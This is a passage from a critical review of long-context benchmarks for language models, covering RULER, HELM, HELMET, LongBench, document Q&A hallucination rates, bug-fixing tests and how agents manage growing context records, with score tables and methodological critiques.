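| Multiple-choice questions on a novel | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| Question answered by one passage | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Question that needs several passages | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| MRCR | 0.214 | 0.171 |

GPT-4.1's performance at this length varied across four tasks. It had the best average of any model but scored only 0.214 on MRCR, where the highest score was 0.256. On the fifth task, summarising a novel, every model scored under 0.18, but that measure counts word overlap with a single reference summary and is a poor guide to quality. Llama 4 Scout's result is hard to reconcile with its advertised 10 million tokens, because at less than 2% of that length it missed about a third of the questions that can be answered from a single passage.

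The models ranked in nearly the same order as on HELM's general capability tests, with a rank correlation of 0.90. A good score on a long-context leaderboard may therefore reflect general ability more than any special skill with long inputs. Measuring the effect of length requires testing the same model at several lengths, and Mai and Attia tested only one length.

### Failures at a hundred tokens

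In *Context Is What You Need*, Paulsen (2025) tested 11 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, to find their maximum effective context window, which the paper defines as the number of tokens at which performance starts to decline measurably. Paulsen reports that a few leading models failed with as few as 100 tokens, that most were much worse by 1,000, and that the gap between stated and effective windows reached more than 99%.

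If that were an effect of length, hardly anyone could use these models for anything. The tasks suggest another explanation. The data were sentences such as "Abigail Holmes has 19 red balloons", with up to 10,000 names, and Paulsen asked four kinds of question:

- how many objects one person has
- how many red objects, or how many balloons, there are
- how many objects there are in total
- which people have red objects, with their numbers joined into one string in alphabetical order of name

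The first question takes the same amount of work however long the list is, but the others take more with every line. At roughly eight tokens a sentence, a 100-token list covers about 12 people and a 1,000-token list about 125. To give the total, the model must add all of their numbers, and one mistake makes the answer wrong. If it handles each number correctly 99% of the time, its chance of a correct total is 89% for 12 numbers and 28% for 125, even if it reads text of any length equally well. The sorting question is harder still, because the model has to select, order and join without an error.

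Paulsen's reported statistics can't show whether length or the amount of work caused the errors. The link between token count and wrong answers was extremely strong, but in three of the four questions the amount of work rises with token count. Paulsen grouped the results for the single lookup into steps of 5,000 tokens and those for the other three questions into steps of 100, which suggests that models coped with far longer lists when they had only one thing to find. The rankings also changed with the question. OpenAI's o4-mini was among the best at adding up selected items and among the worst at the single lookup.

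*NeedleChain* (2025) deliberately produced the same kind of early failure by giving models a set of linked facts, all of which they needed to reach the answer. GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and three Qwen-based models were nearly perfect when they only had to find facts. When they had to combine linked facts, accuracy started to slip beyond ten facts and was low by 50, when the full input was still only about 500 tokens. Their ability to combine facts failed well before the input came near the limit of their context windows.

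Paulsen's study is a useful warning against asking a model to do sums over lists without tools, since a program or spreadsheet does this better. It is weak evidence about how well models use long contexts, and the 99% figure shouldn't be quoted as a measure of reading in general.

### Scores from 2026

Open models now score well above the 2024 results on RULER. In mid-2026, Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results, listed N-3-Super 120B (probably Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super) at 88.3% with 128,000 tokens, 82.5% with 512,000 and 71% with a million. Its score with a million tokens is higher than the 66.6% that the older Llama 3.1 70B scored with 128,000.

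N-3-Super passes Hsieh and colleagues' threshold of 85.6% at 128,000 tokens and fails it at 512,000, so its effective length is between an eighth and a half of its million-token window. Llama 3.1 70B's effective length was half of its window. From Llama 3.1 70B to N-3-Super, usable length grew at least twofold, while the longest length that developers advertise grew about eightfold. The comparison is rough because the N-3-Super scores come from a second-hand listing for the base version, while the 2024 Llama figures are for the chat version.

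Some closed models had already passed this point in 2024. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 94.4% at 128,000 tokens, the longest input Hsieh and colleagues tested, so that part of the gap had closed before most of the criticism appeared. If Subquadratic's own RULER score is right, SubQ Savant passes the mark over its full 4 million tokens, which would be the first such result near that length. The score needs an independent test.

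MRCR has become the largest developers' main long-context test. According to *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all use a version with eight identical requests, which is harder than those with two or four. Wizwand lists a top MRCR score of 89.7, compared with 0.256 (25.6 on the same scale) in HELM the year before. Some of that increase is surely real progress, but the two scores may come from different versions of the test.

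Reasoning settings also make scores harder to compare. OpenAI publishes its scores with the model on the "xhigh" setting, which allows a lot of hidden reasoning, while another tester may use a lower one. A model allowed to list every riddle about cars in its notes, number them and then copy the sixth is doing a different task from one that must answer immediately. *Long Context Benchmarks* therefore warns against comparing MRCR scores from different sources. It also rates developers' own figures as more credible than independent ones, which is debatable because developers choose so much about how their models are tested.

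To rank Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 fairly, one tester would need to run the same version of the test on all three, with the same reasoning allowance, at several lengths up to a million tokens. Context Arena, an independent website, already tests models in a single environment. Until such results settle the ranking, a developer's top MRCR score is good evidence that its newest model beats its last one, but poor evidence that the model beats a competitor's.

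### What constructed tests leave out

Hsieh and colleagues could not check whether RULER's variable-tracking and word-counting tasks predict performance on real work, because real long tasks are hard to score automatically. They suggest using RULER as a quick check of behaviour and prefer more realistic tests where these exist. They also chose tasks that most models do well at 4,000 tokens, so that they could see the effect of length. A score of 96% at 4,000 tokens therefore means that the tasks were easy, and does not show whether the model can handle harder work at that length.

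A model that passes by scoring just above 85.6% still gets about one item in seven wrong, which might be fine for a first search through old emails but useless for checking a contract.

RULER's code is public, so developers can generate millions of similar exercises and train models on them. Some of the gain since 2024 may come from training on finding needles and tracing chains of variables, and it's hard for outsiders to tell how much of that skill carries over to ordinary text.

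Most of these tests use one fixed prompt template per task, so a low score may partly reflect a template that doesn't suit the model. Mai and Attia note that HELM's tasks leave out images, charts, tool use and real conversations with users. HELMET and LongBench V2 get closer to real use with more varied tasks, but testers lose some control over length when they use existing documents.

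## Tests on real documents and code

The tasks in HELMET and LongBench v2 include answering questions about a novel, summarising legal documents and working out how a piece of software fits together. One large study from 2026 used a realistic task with invented documents, so that a program could mark the answers.

### Questions about a collection of documents

Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, measured how often models give wrong or invented answers about documents in their context window. Roig first filled a database with made-up entities and facts, then used fixed templates to turn the records into readable documents. No language model wrote any of the text. The database held every answer. There were three kinds of question:

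- Single-document questions ask for something stated in one document.
- Aggregation questions need several documents, for instance to count, add up or compare.
- Trap questions ask about something that appears nowhere in the collection, or about a detail that a particular document leaves out. Any specific answer is an invention.

The study used 172 billion tokens, nearly all input. It tested 35 open models at up to three lengths, with eight runs at each of four temperatures (temperature controls how random the choice of each token is). Of the 26 models tested at both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, 25 did worse at the longer length. The median loss was 10.4 percentage points. The table shows some of the results, in percent.

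| Model | Accuracy, 32K | Accuracy, 128K | Change (points) | Invented answers to traps, 32K | Invented answers to traps, 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.7 | 86.4 | 83.2 | −3.2 | 17.6 | 10.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 95.5 | 90.5 | −5.0 | 6.4 | 7.7 |
| GLM 4.5 | 97.4 | 87.4 | −10.0 | 1.3 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 68.3 | 49.9 | −18.4 | 44.4 | 52.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 84.8 | 58.3 | −26.5 | 26.5 | 30.6 |
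| Llama 3.1 70B | 69.8 | 42.1 | −27.7 | 53.0 | 56.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.6 | 38.4 | −28.3 | 41.7 | 53.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 24.8 | 28.6 | +3.8 | 47.5 | 28.3 |

The three large Llama 3 models lost more than 25 points each. At 128,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 405B did worse than a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model at 32,000. Every model lost points except the tiny Llama 3.2 1B, which gained. Roig attributes the gain to noise, but the model's rate of invented answers also fell by 19 points. A model that more often fails to find anything will get more trap questions right, so the gain may be a side effect of reading worse.

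Invented answers became more common in 19 of the 26 models. The lowest rate among the models rose from 1.2% at 32,000 tokens to 3.2% at 128,000 and 10.3% at 200,000. That overstates the trend, because GLM 4.5, the best model at the two shorter lengths, wasn't tested at 200,000 tokens. The rate for Qwen3 Next, the best model at that length, rose from 7.0% to 8.0% to 10.3%.

GLM 4.6 did worst, with its rate of invented answers rising from 7% to 14% and then to 72% at 200,000 tokens. *LongBench Pro* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists its window as 198,000 tokens, so the jump to 72% came at about the model's limit. This is a good reason to stay well below the limit, but a poor guide to how the model behaves at, say, 150,000 tokens.

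### What choosing the best setting does

Roig reports each model's accuracy at its best-performing temperature and hardware, chosen separately for each context length. The scores are therefore somewhat higher than users should expect, since users seldom know the best settings in advance.

The effect on the losses depends on which collections are used to tune the temperature. If a company finds the best temperature on 32,000-token collections and keeps it for longer ones, its short score matches Roig's and its long score is the same as Roig's or lower, so its loss is at least as large as the published one. If it tuned on the long collections instead, its loss would be the same or smaller.

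Temperature usually makes little difference. At 32,000 tokens, the median gap between a model's scores at its best and worst temperatures was about two points. For Llama 3.1 405B the gap was 7.9 points, which still leaves a loss of roughly 18 points or more at any one temperature.

Temperature mattered much more for endless repetition. At 128,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B repeated itself endlessly in 14% of its answers at temperature zero, a common choice for factual work, and in 2% at temperature one. The problem hardly occurred at 32,000 tokens, and a table of best settings largely hides it.

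The study is also limited to English and open models, so it gives no figures for Claude, GPT or Gemini. Its documents come from templates and are more uniform than a real company's files, which could make them easier to search or easier to confuse with one another.

### HELMET

*HELMET* (Yen, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested 59 models at five lengths from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. Six of its seven categories come from applications, and the other consists of constructed retrieval tasks, some from RULER. The scores below run from 0 to 100, and each pair gives the score at 8,000 tokens and then at 128,000.

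| Category | What the model has to do | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted facts | Find a number or key | 100 → 99.9 | 100 → 90.7 |
| Passage questions | Answer from Wikipedia passages | 73.9 → 70.2 | 74.0 → 56.2 |
| Citations | Answer at length and cite the right passages | 45.4 → 44.3 | 44.3 → 7.5 |
| Re-ranking | List the ten most relevant passages in order | 86.9 → 50.0 | 83.5 → 24.5 |
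| Book questions | Answer questions about novels and film scripts | 41.8 → 59.3 | 31.2 → 56.3 |
| Summaries | Summarise a novel or a set of legal documents | 28.3 → 43.2 | 26.1 → 31.6 |
| Learning from examples | Sort new items after seeing labelled ones | 82.6 → 86.3 | 71.6 → 81.4 |
| Average | | 65.5 → 64.8 | 61.5 → 49.7 |

GPT-4o's average barely changes with input length, although its score falls 37 points on re-ranking and rises 17 on book questions. The book score rises because HELMET makes an 8,000-token version of a novel by cutting off everything after the first 8,000 tokens, so the passage that answers the question may be missing. Longer inputs can also help with learning from examples, because they hold more examples. They make re-ranking harder because the model has more passages to compare.

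For the passage questions, Yen and colleagues lengthen the input with related passages that lack the answer, as Liu and colleagues did. The answer stays the same, so these questions isolate the effect of length better than the other application categories do. As the input grew, GPT-4o's score fell by about four points and Llama 3.1 70B's by about 18.

HELMET also improves the scoring. Most tasks have short answers that a program can check. For summaries, GPT-4o splits a reference summary into separate claims, checks how many of them the model's summary supports, and then checks the model's sentences against the reference. On novels, the score for GPT-4o's own summaries rose from 13.6 to 32.9 as the input grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. ROUGE, the word-overlap measure that Mai and Attia used for the same novels, rose only from 15.9 to 17.0. The new measure agreed closely with human judgments,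 but one limitation is that GPT-4o scores its own summaries as well as those of other models.

Almost all of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are of little use for judging the best models of 2026. HELMET is now most useful for what it shows about different kinds of task.

### LongBench v2 and LongBench Pro

Bai, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *LongBench v2*, set out to make the questions hard. They hired 97 graduates and students to upload long documents that they had read or used, and to write a multiple-choice question about each. They sent a question back if three language models all got it right, or if a reviewer with a search tool could answer it within three minutes. That left 503 questions:

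- 175 about a single document, such as a financial report or a detective novel
- 125 that need several documents
- 81 that require learning something from the text, such as translating a language from a vocabulary book
- 50 about code repositories
- 39 about long conversation histories
- 33 about tables and other structured data

The score is the share of correct answers, and guessing gives 25%. Human experts got 53.7% with 15 minutes per question. GPT-4o got 50.1%, and o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, got 57.7%. Without the documents, GPT-4o got 33.1%, about 17 points lower. Qwen2.5 72B scored about four points higher when given 32,000 tokens of selected relevant passages than when its 128,000-token window was filled.

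LongBench v2 groups the questions by length, but the groups aren't equally difficult:

| | Under 32K words | 32K to 128K words | Over 128K words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 180 | 215 | 108 |
| Human experts | 47.2% | 59.1% | 53.7% |
| o1-preview | 62.6% | 53.5% | 58.1% |
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 52.4% | 40.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 44.4% | 34.0% | 41.7% |

Bai and colleagues recommend comparing different models within a length group rather than one model's scores across groups, because the mix of tasks differs. GPT-4o's scores appear to decline with length, but the human experts did worst on the shortest documents, which suggests that those questions were harder for reasons unrelated to length.

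The last column covers only 108 questions, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about nine points either way. Its texts, at more than 128,000 words each, also don't fit into a window of 128,000 tokens. Bai and colleagues cut out the middle to make them fit, so many models never saw part of the text they were asked about.

Recent scores are higher. Subquadratic's 68% for SubQ Savant is more than ten points above o1-preview and well above the human experts, although the experts' 15-minute limit is severe for someone reading a novel. Scores from different developers may not be comparable, because some don't use the full set of questions. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) gives the A.X K2 language model's results on all 503 questions and on a filtered set of 416, which leaves out 40% of the code questions and a third of those on structured data.

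LongBench Pro, from a different team, fixes this unevenness by using the same mix of tasks at every length. Chen and colleagues collected English and Chinese documents at six lengths from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens and wrote five questions for each combination of 25 tasks, two languages and six lengths, 1,500 in all. Most of the 46 models still did worse as the documents got longer, but Gemini 2.5 Pro fell only from 74.5 at 8,000 tokens to 71.8 at 256,000. It also had the highest overall score, 73.4. GPT-5 scored 72.6 overall, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 69.9, and MiniMax-Text-01, which has a claimed window of 4 million tokens, scored 45.0.

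Gemini's nearly flat scores are good evidence that a 2025 model could read 256,000 tokens of real text with little drop in performance. The declines of weaker models are harder to interpret because Chen and colleagues cut out the middle of documents that exceeded a model's window, as in LongBench v2, so some of the decline comes from missing text.

The ranking may also be biased toward the five models that drafted the questions. People checked and corrected the drafts, and all five models finished in the top six. They are strong models anyway, but a model may do better on the kind of question it would write.

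### Repairing real software

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real bug reports from open-source projects. A model passes if its repair makes the project's tests succeed. *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing* (Raju, Ji and colleagues, 2026) used 100 of these bugs to test whether models can repair code when everything they need is already in the context window.

Researchers first let models work as agents, in many small steps. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, fixed 31% of the bugs, and its record of past steps generally stayed under 20,000 to 30,000 tokens. The researchers then gave the models one attempt at each bug, using a single 64,000-token prompt that contained every file the correct repair changes, surrounded by other code from the project. GPT-5-nano fixed none of the 100 bugs, and Qwen3-Coder-30B fixed 7%. Many of the repairs gave the wrong line numbers,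 and some tried to change files that didn't exist.

Raju and colleagues describe this as performance that "degrades sharply" in long contexts, but the two tests behind the fall from 31% to zero differ in method as well as length. An agent can run the code, read the error and try again, while a model with one attempt has to write a repair in a strict format, with line numbers, and can't check it. Only GPT-5-nano was tested both ways, and the one-attempt test used only one length. If GPT-5-nano also fixed nothing when given an 8,000-token prompt with just the relevant files, length would have little to do with its failure.

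The study does show that putting the right files in the window isn't enough, at least for small models. Results on LongSWE-bench, a similar test that Raju and colleagues cite, suggest the same for a larger model. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model tested, fixed 22% of the bugs.

### Where the rankings agree

Constructed tests are easier to run than real tasks, and developers could use them instead if both ranked models in the same order. Yen and colleagues checked this with 35 models at 128,000 tokens, using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two tests put the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. No constructed task had an average correlation above 0.8 with the real tasks, and the correlation between RULER's overall score and each category of real task was below 0.85.

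Correlations close to those ceilings would still help separate strong models from weak ones. The simple needle test is much less informative, because most models either pass it perfectly or fail completely. Question answering over passages better predicted performance on the other real tasks.

Individual models can rank very differently on different tests. On the simple needle test at 128,000 tokens, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 36 and Llama 3.1 8B scored 100. On re-ranking at the same length, Gemini scored 60 and Llama scored 14. Gemini also did very well on RULER, so something in the prompt probably caused its low needle score.

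The two Llama 3.1 models that RULER put in a surprising order make a better comparison. The table gives their scores at 128,000 tokens.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| RULER, average | 77.0 | 66.6 |
| HELMET, planted facts | 95.2 | 90.7 |
| HELMET, learning from examples | 83.9 | 81.4 |
| HELMET, passage questions | 59.5 | 56.2 |
| Roig, document questions | 44.2 | 42.1 |
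| HELMET, book questions | 43.2 | 56.3 |
| HELMET, summaries | 27.0 | 31.6 |
| HELMET, re-ranking | 14.0 | 24.5 |
| HELMET, citations | 2.9 | 7.5 |

The small model is ahead on the first five rows, and four of those tasks mostly require finding something in the text. The large model is clearly ahead on books, summaries and re-ranking. RULER's odd result therefore holds on some realistic tasks and reverses on others. A buyer who needs summaries of novels would choose the wrong model if they relied on RULER.

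Unlike a typical retrieval test, Roig's test also includes trap questions, which have no answer. At 32,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 70B answered 90% of the single-document questions correctly but invented answers to 53% of the trap questions, a failure that a test with only answerable questions can't detect.

### Why longer real tasks are usually harder

In Roig's study, longer inputs contain more documents, so aggregation questions such as "how many of these contracts expire in June?" take more work. Qwen3 Coder 480B answered 93.1% of these questions correctly at 32,000 tokens and 60.7% at 200,000.

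Suppose each of those questions needs a fact from every document, and the model handles each document equally well at both lengths. The longer collection has about 6.25 times as many documents, so the expected score is 0.931^6.25, or 64%. Nearly all of the 32-point fall could then come from having more documents to process. This is an upper estimate of their effect, because some aggregation questions involve only a few documents.

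Single-document questions need about the same work at any length, yet the same model fell from 92.9% to 81.7% on them. This is better evidence of an effect of length, but it is imperfect because a bigger collection made from the same templates also contains more distractors that resemble the right record.

Raju and colleagues found that coding agents' failed attempts used more tokens than their successful ones. The long record of an attempt may have confused the model, or a hard bug may have caused both the long record and the failure. The researchers say their data can't separate these explanations.

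Testers have tried several ways around this. *LongBench* (2023), the first benchmark of that name, included a version with a more even spread of lengths. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests models independently, gives every question in its AA-LCR test about 100,000 tokens of documents. This makes models comparable but can't show how a model's performance changes with length. GSM-Infinite, described in *TrajLong* (2026), generates school arithmetic problems and sets the reasoning difficulty and the amount of distracting text separately. LongReason, listed in *Beyond Context Length* (2026), builds long questions by expanding the text around short ones. These last two tests give more control but don't use natural documents.

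Researchers can test a model on a real software task and vary only how much code it sees. *On the Role of Fault Localization Context for LLM-Based Program Repair* (2026) compares repairs of the same bugs with different amounts of surrounding code. More code helped when the repair depended on it, but in other cases it led the model away from the fault. One bug in SymPy, a mathematics library, concerned how zero compares with a logical constant and needed only a small edit. Given the wider context, the model began to redesign the code around it.

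## Agents whose context grows as they work

An agent's context depends on its own actions, whereas in that last study the researchers decided how much code the model saw. At each step, the agent's model writes an instruction, such as a command to open a file, search the web or run a test. A program carries it out, and the software around the model adds both the instruction and the result to the context. The model then uses the whole record to choose its next step.

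Belcak and colleagues measured token use as Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the 500 bugs of SWE-bench Verified. The record of one attempt ended at 48,000 tokens on average. The median was 32,000, and the longest reached the model's 200,000-token limit. Because the model rereads the stored record at every step, it read about 840,000 tokens from its cache per bug while writing fewer than 9,000.

### Ways to shorten the record

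Developers have several ways to keep the record from filling the window:

- Truncation deletes old text. Some versions delete only old tool results, which are usually the bulkiest part.
- Summarising, which developers usually call compaction, has the model write a summary of the record. The software then starts a fresh context with the task and the summary.
- Offloading saves material to a file that the agent can search later.
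- Delegation gives part of the task to a second agent with its own context, which returns only a short result.

Each of these methods can fail on very simple tasks. In *Context Language Models*, Shao, Shen and colleagues (2026) limited GPT-5.4 to 32,000 tokens of context and gave it up to 24 times that much text. Summaries lost facts that the model needed to keep word for word, and sometimes contained invented ones. Offloading with ordinary coding tools freed no space, because the model could copy a large value to a file but the original stayed in its context.

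One remedy is to store the context as a file that the model can edit. On the research benchmark BrowseComp-Plus, this gave an open model 11.4% higher accuracy than the best alternative, with about a fifth less computation. But when a smaller model was trained on such tasks, the version that edited its own context beat one that used plain summaries by only 0.4 points, although it still needed much less computation. A model trained to work from summaries may therefore get most of the gain in accuracy without the new method.

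*CompAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents can still succeed after compaction, when a summary has replaced part of the record. It starts from attempts that had all succeeded without compaction. Agents completed 68.5% of the tasks with the best summarising method and 56.7% on average across methods. These figures probably overstate the harm done by compaction, because agents don't succeed every time and would surely have failed some of the same tasks on a second try even with the full record.

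The damage also varied with the kind of work. The four best methods all failed on 7.3% of the coding tasks, but on 15.2% of the search tasks and 32.0% of the office-style "workspace" tasks. One likely reason is that a coding agent can find the changes it has already made to files, but an agent that has only read things must rely on its summary. A summary can also change the status of a fact, for example by presenting a guess as something the agent had confirmed. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) follows a coding session in which the first compaction came after the agent had settled on an approach but before it had built anything, so its decision existed only in the record.

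### Search agents that give up early

Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, tested four large open models as research agents that could search for and read documents, without shortening the record. The questions came from the benchmarks BrowseComp and xbench-DeepSearch, which use the live web, and BrowseComp-Plus, which uses a fixed collection of documents. Each agent had a context window of 200,000 to 256,000 tokens and up to 100 turns.

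A separate model sorted the runs by how they ended and agreed with human reviewers 98.7% of the time on a sample of 300. The table shows the results on BrowseComp, in percent.

| Model | Correct | Confident but wrong | Uncertain and wrong | Gave up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.0 | 44.6 | 10.6 | 26.2 | 18.6 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 36.0 | 10.6 | 48.2 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3.5 | 35.0 | 11.6 | 33.6 | 19.8 |
| GLM-4.7 | 33.8 | 8.0 | 19.6 | 38.6 |

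The last two columns account for 45% to 58% of the runs. In BrowseComp, the agents always stopped before reaching the context limit or the 100-turn limit. They were also able to answer many of the questions. Each model tried every question five times, and even on questions it usually got right, its failures often involved giving up or answering with doubts.

These endings became more frequent as the record grew and as more of the steps showed the agent struggling, meaning that it made no progress or repeated failed attempts. Telling the agent to keep searching hardly helped. With GLM-4.7 on BrowseComp, their share fell only from 58.2% to 57.8%.

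Hard questions produce both long records and many failed attempts, so these patterns can't show what made the agents stop. Changing the record is a better test, and Xia and colleagues compared seven ways of doing so on two of the models. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, across the three benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen3.5 | GLM-4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 54.4 | 51.8 |
| Summarise when the record reaches a set length | 59.3 | 60.4 |
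| Summarise every ten turns | 60.7 | 58.2 |
| Summarise when the agent is struggling | 59.3 | 60.3 |
| At a set length, delete all tool results but the last | 60.3 | 59.5 |
| Keep only the tool results of the last three turns | 60.1 | 59.9 |
| Keep the last three turns' results and summarise at a set length | 62.9 | 60.2 |
| Delegate to other agents | 64.9 | 57.5 |

Every method beat keeping everything in context, by roughly 5 to 10 points, and most differences between the methods were small. Delegation was the best method for Qwen3.5 but the worst of the seven for GLM-4.7, so a team would have to test it on its own model.

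When Qwen3.5 summarised its record each time it reached 32,000 tokens, its accuracy on BrowseComp rose from 35.0% to 46.6%, and its tool calls per question rose from 22 to 58. It almost stopped giving up or answering with doubts, but 38% of its runs now ran out of turns without an answer. Xia and colleagues conclude that a shorter record helps mainly by keeping the agent working. They also say that accuracy generally rises as the summarising threshold drops, but the evidence for this is weak, because the difference between 45.0% at 64,000 tokens and 46.6% at 32,000 is well within the variation between runs.

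Since extra work seemed to be what helped, the researchers also tried repeated attempts. They ran each question eight times with the full record, discarded runs that ended in doubt or without an answer, and chose among the remaining answers. Discarding those runs raised accuracy by 2.6 to 4.9 points compared with choosing among all eight. This works because agents are less often right when they express doubt. Without any context management, about three-quarters of Qwen3.5's confident answers on BrowseComp were right, compared with about one in sixteen of its uncertain ones. At a similar number of tool calls, the best context-management method still did better than repeated attempts on BrowseComp and BrowseComp-Plus, while repeated attempts did as well or better on xbench-DeepSearch.

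The sorting relied on the models' reasoning, so Xia and colleagues left out closed models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, whose developers usually encrypt it.

### More steps or more tokens?

Mittal (2026) comes close to giving the opposite advice in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, warning that cutting the context to save money is likely to backfire. The study covers nine models and 10,664 attempts at invented tasks, such as keeping several account balances up to date or applying a series of edits to a short string. Each task takes a set number of steps, from 2 to 32, and each step depends on those before it.

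To separate the number of steps from the length of the context, Mittal presented the same tasks in three ways. The slope in the table is the change in log-odds each time the number of steps doubles. (The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a success rate of 80% means odds of 4.)

| Version | What the model gets | Slope | Odds left after each doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
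| Natural | One instruction per turn, with the full history | −0.44 | 64% |
| Compressed | One instruction per turn, with only a carried-over state and recent history | −0.69 | 50% |
| Padded | All instructions in a single prompt | −0.40 | 67% |

Despite its name, the padded version adds no filler. These slopes would reduce a success rate of 80% at two steps to 41% at 32 steps in the natural version and 20% in the compressed one. The padded version declined about as fast as the natural one but started lower, and the natural version did best at every number of steps.

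Mittal argues that if long contexts caused the decline, the compressed version should have declined more slowly. It declined faster, so Mittal concludes that the cause must be the number of dependent steps. The experiment supports the first half of this argument better than the second. The compressed version removed history that the models evidently needed, which shows that cutting the wrong history hurts performance. But 32 short instructions probably fill no more than a few thousand tokens, so no version tested a context near the length at which agents run into trouble. Testing length itself would require adding unrelated text while keeping the number of steps the same, as researchers have done with single prompts.

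In another of the study's tasks, the agent follows a hidden chain by inspecting one link at a time. Seven of the nine models always succeeded with two links, but none succeeded more than a third of the time with sixteen. Mittal concludes that agents will inevitably fail on long enough tasks because small chances of error compound. The models included Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, which are far behind current ones, and the tasks gave them little chance to notice and fix mistakes. The projections to longer tasks are also hard to follow. An average success rate of 61% per step would give about 2% after eight steps, but the paper projects 42%.

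Current agents can work on real software well past sixteen steps. In *ProgramDistill* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra averaged 229 steps per attempt and succeeded 84.3% of the time. In this test, features are removed from a working web application, and the agent must restore them by studying an intact copy. The features depend on one another. For example, a user must log in before creating a project board, and create the board before adding cards. The depth of a task is the number of missing features, from one to eight.

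Success fell sharply with depth, even for the best models. Astra restored everything in all tasks with one missing feature and in 64% of those with eight, while Claude Opus 5 fell from 96% to 32%. Deeper tasks also produced longer contexts, so Kim and colleagues checked whether length could explain the decline. Median context per step grew from 47,500 tokens at depth 1 to 107,500 at depth 8. Most of that growth happened by depth 4, but success kept falling at greater depths.

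They then grouped the attempts of all nine models by average context length. The table gives success rates in percent for five of the eight depths.

| Average context per step | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 | Depth 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000–80,000 tokens | 82.6 | 77.1 | 51.8 | 46.4 | 24.2 |
| 80,000–120,000 tokens | 77.0 | 58.9 | 39.5 | 30.1 | 22.5 |
| 120,000–200,000 tokens | 54.5 | 68.8 | 33.3 | 25.4 | 23.1 |

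Success falls sharply with depth in every row, so longer contexts can't be the whole explanation. Length also seems to matter in the middle columns, where attempts with the longest contexts did 18 to 21 points worse than those with the shortest. Part of that gap may exist because some tasks are harder than others at the same depth. When Kim and colleagues compared attempts at the same task, longer contexts correlated slightly with better results (+0.11). But that comparison mixes models, and a strong model that checks its work more often will have both a longer record and a better score.

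Kim and colleagues' results fit Mittal's conclusion that dependent work drives much of the decline, and they come from much stronger agents at realistic context lengths. They don't support the claim that length has no effect, because the study didn't control context length. The agents also did less checking per feature as the tasks got deeper, looking at the intact application about 35 times when one feature was missing and about 8 times per feature when eight were missing. Agents may therefore fail deep tasks partly because they don't increase their effort in proportion to the work.

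### The same task with more to read

*LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) found a similar shortfall in effort when it directly varied the size of the records behind 15 office and data tasks. In one task, the agent must collect all final exams from a course website and an email inbox and enter them in a spreadsheet. The instructions stay the same, but the website and inbox can hold from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens of relevant and irrelevant text. The table shows the success rates, in percent.

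| Model | Window | 8K | 32K | 128K | 256K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 200K | 96.0 | 84.0 | 34.0 | 14.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 400K | 72.0 | 60.0 | 38.7 | 21.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,050K | 64.0 | 40.0 | 21.3 | 17.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 130K | 78.7 | 61.3 | 10.7 | 6.7 |
| Kimi K2 | 260K | 74.7 | 38.7 | 8.0 | 2.7 |

Some of the decline occurred because the record outgrew the model's window. The software then kept only the most recent part, and Claude and DeepSeek made many extra tool calls to recover what they had lost. But Gemini 3 Flash also declined, from 64.0% to 17.3%, even though its window was larger than the record.

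When the material exceeded about 96,000 tokens, most agents stopped reading more. One agent, asked to list all products in a shop that met certain criteria, fetched the first 100, found none that qualified and stopped, although the shop had more than 200. Other agents ignored an instruction to keep a file's column names, or found a sensor reading of 1.61 and later recorded it as 2.46.

A bigger inbox means more work as well as more text, as with Roig's larger document collections. Zeng and colleagues' design can't separate the effect of context length from the effect of the extra work, although they say it isolates context length.

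They also tried six ways of managing the context, with 128,000 tokens of material. Each score comes from about 75 attempts, so a difference of less than ten points could easily be chance. Summarising the record changed the scores of three models by less than three points. The most convincing gains came from letting the model write a program that calls the tools and returns only the final result. This raised the success rate of all four models tested: from 10.7% to 24.0% for DeepSeek-V3.2, from 21.3% to 30.7% for Gemini 3 Flash, from 38.7% to 49.3% for GPT-5.2 and from 34.0% to 40.0% for Claude Opus 4.5. A program can page through all 200 products without stopping early, and the long lists never enter the context. Because this method both shortens the context and reduces the number of separate decisions, the gains don't show which of the two matters more.

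### Working with short contexts on purpose

Belcak and colleagues ask whether agents need long contexts at all. They ran Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on six multi-step benchmarks, including software repair, command-line work and looking things up in Wikipedia. In one version, the agent kept its full record. In the others, it had to summarise and start again whenever the record reached a threshold, with total limits as low as 8,000 to 48,000 tokens.

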